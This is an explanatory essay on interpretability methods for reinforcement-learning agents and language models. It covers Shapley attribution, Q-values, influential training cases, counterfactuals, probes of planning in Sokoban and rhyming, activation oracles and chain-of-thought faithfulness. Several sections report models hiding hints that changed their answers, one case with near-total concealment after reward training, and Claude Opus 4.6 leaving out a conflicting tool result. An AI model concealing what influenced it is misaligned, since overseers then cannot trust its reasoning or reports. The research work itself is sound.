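Nobody knows the full mechanism of a trained agent, so nobody can judge whether a saliency map as a whole is correct. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) reproduced the Atari console exactly for 64 games, in a form that lets researchers trace how each part of the machine affects each pixel. Researchers can therefore test explanation methods on a complex system whose every step is known. But an agent that learns to play on the console is still a black box.

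### Shapley attribution

Patient records are easier to explain than images in one respect, because each input already has a meaning. A common way to divide a model's output among such inputs is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players. Let v(C) be the output when the model knows only the inputs in the set C, and let n be the number of inputs. The share of input i is

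φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], with the sum running over every set C that does not contain i.

The second bracket is the amount input i adds when the inputs in C are already known. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The share of input i is therefore the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

Suppose a score for giving a vasopressor is 0 when the model receives neither blood pressure nor lactate, 0.2 with blood pressure alone, 0.3 with lactate alone and 0.8 with both.

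| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Lactate first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The shares add up to the full 0.8. Used separately, the two inputs contribute a total of 0.5, and the other 0.3 appears only when the model has both. The formula splits that 0.3 equally between them. A model that added 0.35 for blood pressure and 0.45 for lactate would produce the same explanation, but removing the lactate value would lower its output by 0.45, compared with 0.6 for this model.

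*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the case for Shapley values, which divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. Only this division satisfies a short list of fairness rules, including that the shares add up to the total and that an input that never changes the output gets nothing. However, the guarantee holds for a given function v, which specifies what the model would output with some inputs missing, and someone has to choose that function.

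In the invented hospital, whose model reads only the ward, that decision changes how much credit each input receives. SHAP, a widely used software package, fills in missing values from the whole population. For a patient on ward A with high lactate, this gives the ward a share of 0.35 and lactate 0, which is correct. The alternative is to use values typical of patients who resemble this one in the known inputs. As in the deletion test, lactate then partly stands in for the ward. The ward's share falls to 0.245 and lactate receives 0.105, even though the model never reads it. Beechey and colleagues mostly use this alternative, because mixing values from unrelated patients can create patients who could not exist. They insist that users know which assumption was used to calculate the shares.

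The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. The AI Clinician's 48 variables have about 281 trillion subsets, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample.

With a planner, the choice of output to divide up also matters. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between the agent's behaviour, the return it obtains and a prediction of that return. In their example, a driverless car follows a road sign to the right, though the road to the left is equally long. The sign explains the turn but does not affect the length of the journey. The distance printed on the sign helps predict that length whether or not the car uses it.

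They also describe a noughts-and-crosses agent that must block its opponent or lose. With perfect play, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is zero in every position and each square's share of it is also zero. Explaining the actual return instead gives the largest shares to the opponent's two marks, which are the reason to block. Several earlier studies applied SHAP only to the predicted return. In sepsis, such an explanation would probably give high lactate a large negative share because patients with high lactate die more often. That would show a doctor how ill the patient is, but not why the policy chose the dose.

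*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with the same three targets. Individual explanations are hard to combine into a picture of the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues proved that an input's shares in the probability of an action always average to zero over all the states the agent visits, because each share measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour.

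### The gap between Q-values

Unlike attribution, Q-values show a doctor whether another dose would have been nearly as good. Suppose a policy scores three doses at 62, 61 and 40. On the AI Clinician's reward scale, again ignoring the discount, these scores mean survival chances of 81%, 80.5% and 70%. The policy recommends the first dose but scores the second almost as high. If a doctor prefers the second for a reason missing from the data, such as fluid on the patient's lungs, choosing it lowers predicted survival by half a percentage point, compared with 11 points for the third. The survival figures assume that the policy will also choose every later dose, so they no longer apply if the doctor takes over.

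The gap does not show how many patients each score is based on. Suppose the 62 comes from six patients and the 61 from 160. If each score were a simple survival rate, the standard error, which measures the likely size of a chance error, would be about 32 points of Q-value for the top-scoring dose and 6 for the second. A lead of 1 point would then be meaningless. If the 40 comes from ten patients, even the gap of 22 could be due to chance.

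Picking the highest score makes the problem worse, because when a policy compares many uncertain estimates, the highest often belongs to a dose whose patients happened to do well. The policy chose its aggressive treatment for the bypass patient in this way, based on six survivors. A display of Q-values should therefore include the number of patients and the uncertainty for each dose.

Some errors would remain even with data from more patients. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, and those patients also die most often. Ji and colleagues point out that if the model's states leave out how ill the patients were, never treating anyone can look like a good policy, and that sepsis studies have produced high estimated values for giving no drugs. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related flaw in methods that give recorded patients more weight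 when their treatment matches the policy's advice. Because doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, a policy that never treated anyone would match almost none of the recorded deaths, and its estimated value would be far too high.

### The predicted outcome of another dose

A simulation can show step by step the future that a Q-value sums up in one number. It starts from the patient's current state, replaces the recommended dose with another, and uses a model of how patients respond to predict what happens next. The doctor can then compare the predicted blood pressure or survival under each dose.

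If only one 4-hour dose changes, the policy may correct the difference at the next step, and the two courses will look alike. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that answers questions about reinforcement-learning agents, therefore lets a user hold the alternative action for a chosen period. It can also simulate a smoother version of the agent's behaviour or a different policy. Saulières found six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative one. Most compare rewards, and some also compare how often each action occurs or the kinds of risk involved.

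These comparisons are only as accurate as the model of the patient. A doctor can recognise an absurd forecast, such as the bypass patient's early discharge, so the simulation is a good way to find errors in the model, but a wrong forecast that looks normal is much harder to notice. Even an accurate forecast does not show that the policy chose the dose because of the displayed outcome, unless the policy used the same forecast.

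### Influential training cases

If an estimate depends on a few past patients, someone can look at them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, estimate the Q-value of a dose by averaging over similar patients who received it. A case's influence is the change in the estimate when the researchers remove that case. If the average over n patients is q and the removed patient contributed y, the estimate changes by

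(q − y) / (n − 1)

The dose's score of 62 came from six patients. Removing one who contributed 100 changes the score by (62 − 100) / 5 = −7.6, to 54.4. That is below the rival dose's 61, so the recommendation depended on a single survivor. With 160 patients, the same removal would lower the score by only 0.24, and the dose would still be recommended. In a planner, the removal also changes the values of earlier states, because those are computed from the values of the states that follow them.

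Gottesman and colleagues tried this on intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They used 346 patient records to evaluate a policy of giving the treatment most common among similar patients. Six of the 6,863 recorded steps each changed the policy's estimated value by more than 5% when removed, and one changed it by 29%. At that step, the patient's blood pressure had apparently collapsed, but nobody treated it. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable readings before and after, and judged that the low value was probably a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. When the researchers replaced it with the previous normal reading, the step lost its influence. In another flagged case, treatment seemed to arrive one step too late. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and correcting it removed that step's influence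 too.

This is one of the few outside methods that gives doctors a question they are well placed to answer, which is whether a patient is typical. But removing cases one at a time cannot detect an error shared by thousands of records. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already dying, no single record would stand out. The list of most influential patients also depends on the estimation method. When the group applied three methods to the same simulated cancer data, each produced a different list.

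The influence scores in this study explain the estimated value of a fixed policy. Finding out which cases shaped the policy itself requires retraining without them. *TREX* (2026) describes an approach that removes whole trajectories, because an agent's decision usually results from a sequence of past experiences. It then trains smaller policies on the remaining trajectories and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing ones.

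### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to another action. In the invented hospital, moving the patient from ward A to ward B is such a change, and a correct search could never return a change in lactate.

Usually several different changes would reverse a decision. In the Shapley example, suppose the system advises the drug when the score is above 0.5. The patient's score is 0.8, and it falls to 0.3 without the blood pressure value and to 0.2 without the lactate value, so removing either value reverses the advice. A system that reports only one of these changes gives the impression of a single cause, and which one it reports depends on how its designers measure the size of a change.

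With images, the search has to avoid meaningless changes to scattered pixels. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method for Atari agents that compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, finds the nearest list for which the policy picks the other move, and converts that list back into an image. They point out that the altered screen may look similar to the original but be many moves away from it in play. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactuals for reinforcement learning have so far been limited to simplified settings such as grid games and Atari.

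Newer methods change the policy or the sequence of actions rather than the state. *BXRL* (2026) adapts a method that searches for the smallest change to a policy that would bring it to a chosen level of performance, so that the search targets a chosen behaviour instead. For a driving agent that often collides, the search might find a policy that slows down more often when the next car is close but is otherwise almost unchanged. Several equally small changes may exist, and the search can find a different one each time it runs. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes methods that look for alternative sequences differing from the original by at most k actions. For a sepsis patient given 18 doses over 72 hours, a method with k = 2 would look for one or two doses that, if changed, would have led to a better predicted outcome. This identifies a possible mistake in the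 treatment but does not explain why the policy made it.

### Goals, plans and earlier steps

Saliency maps, Shapley shares and ordinary counterfactuals all describe the state in front of the agent, so they can miss reasons that lie in its goals or rewards. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a driverless taxi that takes a detour with a passenger on board because it is on its way to collect somebody else. The useful explanation is that the taxi would have taken the direct road if its current goal had been to deliver this passenger. A decision can also depend on the reward used in training. Gottesman and colleagues rewarded good blood pressure, while the AI Clinician's only reward was for survival at 90 days. Policies trained on these rewards could recommend different doses for the same patient. The reward is not one of the patient's measurements, so dividing credit among those measurements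 would not show why the doses differ.

Earlier steps are easier to include, at least for language-model agents, whose input is the record of the run so far. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) reveals that record to the model one piece at a time and measures how much each piece raises the probability of the final action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses the same score as a deliberately simple baseline:

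sᵢ = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Here y is the action to explain and c₁ to cᵢ are the first i pieces of the record. Suppose an agent cancels a flight, and the probability of that action was 0.04 before it read a certain web page and 0.60 afterwards. The page scores log(0.60 / 0.04), or about 2.7. If a later message repeats the page's content and raises the probability to 0.66, it scores only about 0.1. Yet deleting the page might have changed nothing, because the message would have had the same effect. Shapley values avoid this dependence on order by averaging each piece's score over all orders, but this takes much more computation and uses histories that could never have happened.

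A plan is harder to capture in an explanation because it involves actions that have not yet been recorded. Suppose a sepsis policy gives fluid now because it will start a vasopressor in eight hours. With a table such as the AI Clinician's, a developer could forbid the later vasopressor, recalculate the Q-values and check whether the fluid dose still has the highest value. For a neural network, simulating the patient without the vasopressor would show what happens to the patient, but not whether the network's choice of fluid depended on giving the drug later.

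## Reading a plan inside the network

To tell whether a policy gives fluid now because it will start a vasopressor later, we need to know what its network computes before it acts. If the network works out later doses before it chooses the current one, those doses must leave some trace in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers have looked for such traces in game-playing agents and language models, and have altered them to see whether the behaviour changes.

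### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for finding a trace is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one concept from the activations. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights, wₖ. It multiplies every activation in the list g by the matching weight and adds up the results:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. To train the probe, researchers run the trained network on many cases, record its activations and label each case with the correct answer. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's.

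Suppose a dosing network has two activations, g = (2, 1), and a probe uses them to predict whether the policy will give a vasopressor in eight hours. The probe's weights are (1, −1) for "yes" and (−1, 1) for "no". The score for "yes" is 2 − 1 = 1 and the score for "no" is −2 + 1 = −1, so the probe predicts that the policy will give the drug.

A probe could predict the later dose correctly even if the network has no plan. Sicker patients are more likely to need a vasopressor later, so the probe could succeed using activations that encode only how sick the patient is. In the invented hospital, the model doesn't use lactate, but a probe could still predict with 80% accuracy whether a patient's lactate is high, because the activations encode the ward.

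An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. Researchers add the probe's weights for a different answer to the activations, then run the rest of the network. Adding the "no" weights gives (2, 1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 2), and the probe now reads "no". If the fluid dose also changes, that is evidence that the choice of fluid depended on the later vasopressor. If the dose stays the same, the probe was probably reading something the network did not use for this choice.

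### A plan in a box-pushing puzzle

The most complete test of this kind uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays it well. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its moves. It learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves. The agent's network has three layers, and each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers, called the cell state, for each of the grid's 64 squares. The network updates this memory three times before every move.

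An agent could play well without planning if it had learned a large set of reflexes. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never), so a probe that reads the 32 numbers for one square needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights. They took the correct values from the rest of each game after the agent had finished it. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, where the probes predicted these future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. Letting a probe read the neighbouring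 squares too, with 1,440 weights, hardly improved its predictions, so the network stores most of the information about a square's future at that square.

When the researchers drew the probes' readings on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, though one was sometimes missing. The routes grew over several updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games, the network first formed a direct route that was impossible and then replaced it with a longer one. These examples were selected, but a measurement over 1,000 games supports them. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the probes' readings matched its later moves better over those updates. An agent that only reacted to the board would have gained little from waiting.

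To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long solution. In one type, the agent itself could take either of two paths to the boxes. In the other, it could push a box to its target by either of two routes. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers then changed the cell state at selected squares (x, y):

g′ₓ,ᵧ = gₓ,ᵧ + wₖ

On the short route they added the probe's weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added its weights for the direction that led along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and compared the results with those from random weights of similar size.

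| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path: probe weights | Random weights | Box takes the long route: probe weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. Their success also varied widely between random sets. The evidence for box routes in layer 1 is therefore fairly weak, while the results for the agent's own path are strong in every layer. After an intervention, the probes often showed a new route across the whole board, including squares the researchers had not intervened on.

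### How the network builds and abandons a route

These experiments show that the agent uses its routes, but they don't show how it computes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the computation from the weights of a network with the same design. They looked at one of the 32 numbers at a time across all squares, which gives a map of the board called a channel. Many channels stand for a direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right, so anyone can read the route without a probe. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, they classed 59 as path channels and could not interpret 21.

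A kernel is a small set of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Suppose a box could reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right, but a wall blocks the first route after three squares. The network first puts positive values beside the box and the target. At each update, an extension kernel copies the value in the "right" channel one square further right, extending the route away from the box. Another kernel extends routes backwards from the target. Where the route meets the wall, the network adds a negative value, which the backward kernel copies back square by square until it has cancelled the route all the way to the box. The "down" channel now has the highest value at the box, and it suppresses the other directions there.

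Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering parts of the network. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections through which one direction suppresses another left both routes active. When they strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

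Changing the path channels directly also gave better control than using probes. The group succeeded in changing the agent's next move 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 82.5% with probes for the same concept. For the agent's own movement, the success rate was 53.2% with the channels and 20.7% with probes. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only happened to vary with the plan. Bush and colleagues' higher figures come from a different test, in which the agent had to follow one of two prepared routes.

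The researchers wrote a different plan into the network, and the agent carried it out. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and later moves, which could exist because both depend on something else. The weights also show how a route forms and why a blocked one disappears. A saliency map of the Sokoban board could not have shown this, because a route the agent has considered and dropped is not on the board.

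However, Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the network used before they could look for them, and probes for push directions would miss a plan that the network stored in other terms. Guessing is easy in Sokoban because each move has a predictable result and the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. A sepsis policy has no such layout, and the same dose can have different effects on two patients who look alike in the data.

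A decoded plan also does not explain why the agent values its goal, or why it prefers one route to another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not fall as a route gets longer, even though Sokoban's reward takes off 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first, and the group used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Similarly, a probe might show that a sepsis policy plans to give fluid now and a vasopressor in eight hours, but not whether the policy had learned that this sequence saves lives or had only copied a habit of the doctors in its training data.

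### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there is no board on which to draw its plan as arrows. Rhyming verse is a simple test of whether it plans ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continues a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit".

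The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network without choosing concepts in advance. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". The same kind of change at any other token had no effect on the last word. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

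Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model had not planned or the substitute had missed the plan, and the method gives no way to determine which. They estimate that, across all kinds of prompt, the method gives satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and the cases they published are the successes.

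Other models seem to plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the job title that comes next. In the open Qwen-3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. On rhyming couplets, even the large models often chose a rhyme early but did not shape the line to lead up to its last word.

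A probe alone would have been misleading about where some models keep their rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of open models and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, with a wide margin of error (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, so these models were not using the rhyme information at the line break. They look back at the last word of the first line whenever they need the rhyme, and changing the activations at that word did redirect them.

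### Plans and decisions in language-model agents

An agent has to choose a series of actions rather than a single rhyming word. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to walk to a goal square, one step at a time. From the model's activations, they trained one set of probes to reconstruct the map and another to read the model's next ten moves.

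The maps were rough. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a small neural network used as a probe identified 75.7%. The probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, but missed many walls. Plans were harder to read. Using activations recorded just after the model had finished its written reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve about 0.1%, so the activations do contain some information about later moves, but the forecasts are wrong too often for a supervisor to rely on them.

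A flexible probe might also solve the maze itself, using any map it finds in the activations. The researchers tested for this with plan probes of three sizes. The largest did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probes were reading the moves from the activations rather than computing them.

The decoded maps may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activations. This would mean the agent was heading for the goal but was wrong about the goal's position or its own. But the experiment did not show that the agent uses this map to choose its moves. Changing one layer's activations at the positions where the probes had read them did not alter its moves. Only changes to all layers at once had an effect, and only at the maze tokens or just before the move.

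The agent also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs in one version of the maze. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Even a perfect reading of its route to the key could not confirm this, because the reason would lie in its training.

A single decision is much easier to read than a plan. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes on activations from just before two open models began to write their reasoning to predict whether the models would call a tool. For both models on both sets of tasks, the best probes ranked a case that led to a tool call above one that did not over 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found the decision readable in most layers of nearly every model it tested, though less accurately.

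Much of this could come from the request itself, since a question that plainly needs a calculator will probably lead to a calculator call. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore intervened as well. They took the average activations before tool calls, μ₊, and the average before answers without a tool, μ₋, and added a multiple α of the difference to the activations h:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. When the models reasoned before acting, the strongest push reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool could only set the volume. The model originally explained that it could not play music, but after the push it set the volume to 100 and justified the choice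 in its written reasoning.

The strongest setting added 12 to 30 times the average difference between the two groups, far more than would occur in ordinary use. The weakest setting reversed only 3% to 29% of decisions. This direction in the activations can therefore influence a tool call, but in a normal run the decision may depend mostly on something else.

### Descriptions in plain language

Researchers can use probes to test only for things they think to look for. A newer approach trains a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer free-form questions about activations, such as which secret word a model is hiding. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts. If a developer asked such an oracle about a hidden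 plan, it could answer that there was none because it was unable to report the relevant concepts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a text z, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two copies train together to make the error as small as possible:

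error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the rebuilt activation. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Training rewards a text for being useful to the second copy, which does not guarantee that every statement in the text is true.

For the carrot couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, sometimes in odd lines about a mouse in a cat's house. The description had therefore captured something the model used, but editing it did not reliably produce a complete new plan.

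The descriptions also contained many false details, such as quotations that were nowhere in the poem, and further training did not reduce them. General themes were right more often than specific claims, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends confirming those by other methods. The system also writes hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so running it on every token of a long agent run would take too much computation. Anthropic has used it to audit new models before release and in a separate test where auditors searched an older model for a deliberately planted fault.

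In an audit before release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing features, as in the poem study. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while the model read the question, had outweighed one for the tool's 92. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

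## Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models often write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A doctor or developer can read these steps as an explanation without using a probe, but it is hard to know how the steps relate to the model's computation. They may leave out something important, as when Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention that its rigged tool had returned a different answer.

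### How the text can relate to the decision

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so written steps can help produce the answer. Suppose a doctor asks a model how much more fluid to give a patient who weighs 80 kg, with a target of 30 mL per kg and 1,500 mL already given. The model writes that the target is 2,400 mL, then that 900 mL remain. If it uses the written 2,400 when it subtracts 1,500, that line is part of the computation.

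The text can also be incomplete. Suppose a colleague's note in the file recommends 500 mL, and the model does the same arithmetic but then advises 500 mL "to be cautious". The text describes the arithmetic accurately but leaves out the note that changed the advice.

The text can also be an explanation written after the decision. The network may settle on an answer before it writes anything, as the probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues suggested for tool calls, and then write steps that lead to it. If a hospital asked a language model to explain one of the AI Clinician's doses, the explanation would always be of this kind, because the table would already have set the dose. Such an explanation can still be true, but it played no part in the decision.

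Researchers use four interventions to tell these cases apart.

| Intervention | Informative result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a step | The answer changes, so the model was using the text | The model may work the step out again from the question |
| Corrupt a step (2,400 becomes 2,000) | The answer follows the error (500 mL, not 900) | The model may notice the error and correct it |
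| Edit the question (80 kg becomes 60 kg) | Text and answer both change (300 mL) | If the detail doesn't matter, the answer should stay the same |
| Plant a hint | The answer moves to the hint and the text omits it, so the record is incomplete | The result covers only that kind of hint |

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and reworded the reasoning of Claude models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task. A single faithfulness score for a model can therefore be misleading.

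### Planted hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's best-known test of written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The measure is the share of those cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint:

disclosure rate = (answers the hint changed, with the hint disclosed) / (all answers the hint changed)

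Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often to earn reward, the model disclosed them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, most of them newer, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The disclosure rate averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had almost no bearing on the rate.

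These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, and much of the difference comes from how the models were tested. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for disclosure, and the developer may have updated the model between the studies. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable. In that study, the newer DeepSeek model disclosed more often than R1, and the newer of two Qwen models disclosed more often than the older one (68.3% against 56.3%).

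The rate also depends on what counts as disclosure. Young scored every case twice. The first method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second used keyword rules that counted any mention of the hint as disclosure, and a panel of three models judged the cases without a keyword.

| Hint | Reasoning depends on the hint | Keyword rules, then panel |
|---|---|---|
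| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model itself chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Data attached to the question list B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer only about half the time. Even a bare mention is useful to a careful reader, who can then ask whether the opinion mattered. The models least often disclosed hints that applied social pressure, and hospital records contain many similar cues, such as a senior colleague's earlier diagnosis.

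Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them.

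Commercial models gave a similar result on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it.

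These explanations were two to four sentences long, so they are closer to Young's final answers than to a full chain of thought. A subtler cue, making B the correct option in every worked example, had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

### Removing the evidence a step cites

Planted hints can reveal what an explanation omits, but not whether the evidence it cites affected the answer. To test this, Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each supported by a short quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which suggests that most of the cited evidence was not necessary on its own.

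This tests the role of the evidence in the question, since the researchers never altered the written steps. Exam questions also repeat their clues. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Blanking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves a later phrase about the baby's hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the silver hair and blood cells still point to the same rare syndrome. A doctor could honestly cite all three findings and give the same diagnosis without any one of them.

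Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For ChatGPT, a removal corrected an initially wrong answer 31% of the time and made a correct one wrong 5% of the time. But ChatGPT initially had about 8 wrong answers and 92 correct ones, so removals corrected the equivalent of 2.5 answers and made 4.6 wrong, and accuracy fell slightly.

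In September 2026, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*). Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. On average, 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong, so by this measure the explanations were less faithful for correct answers.

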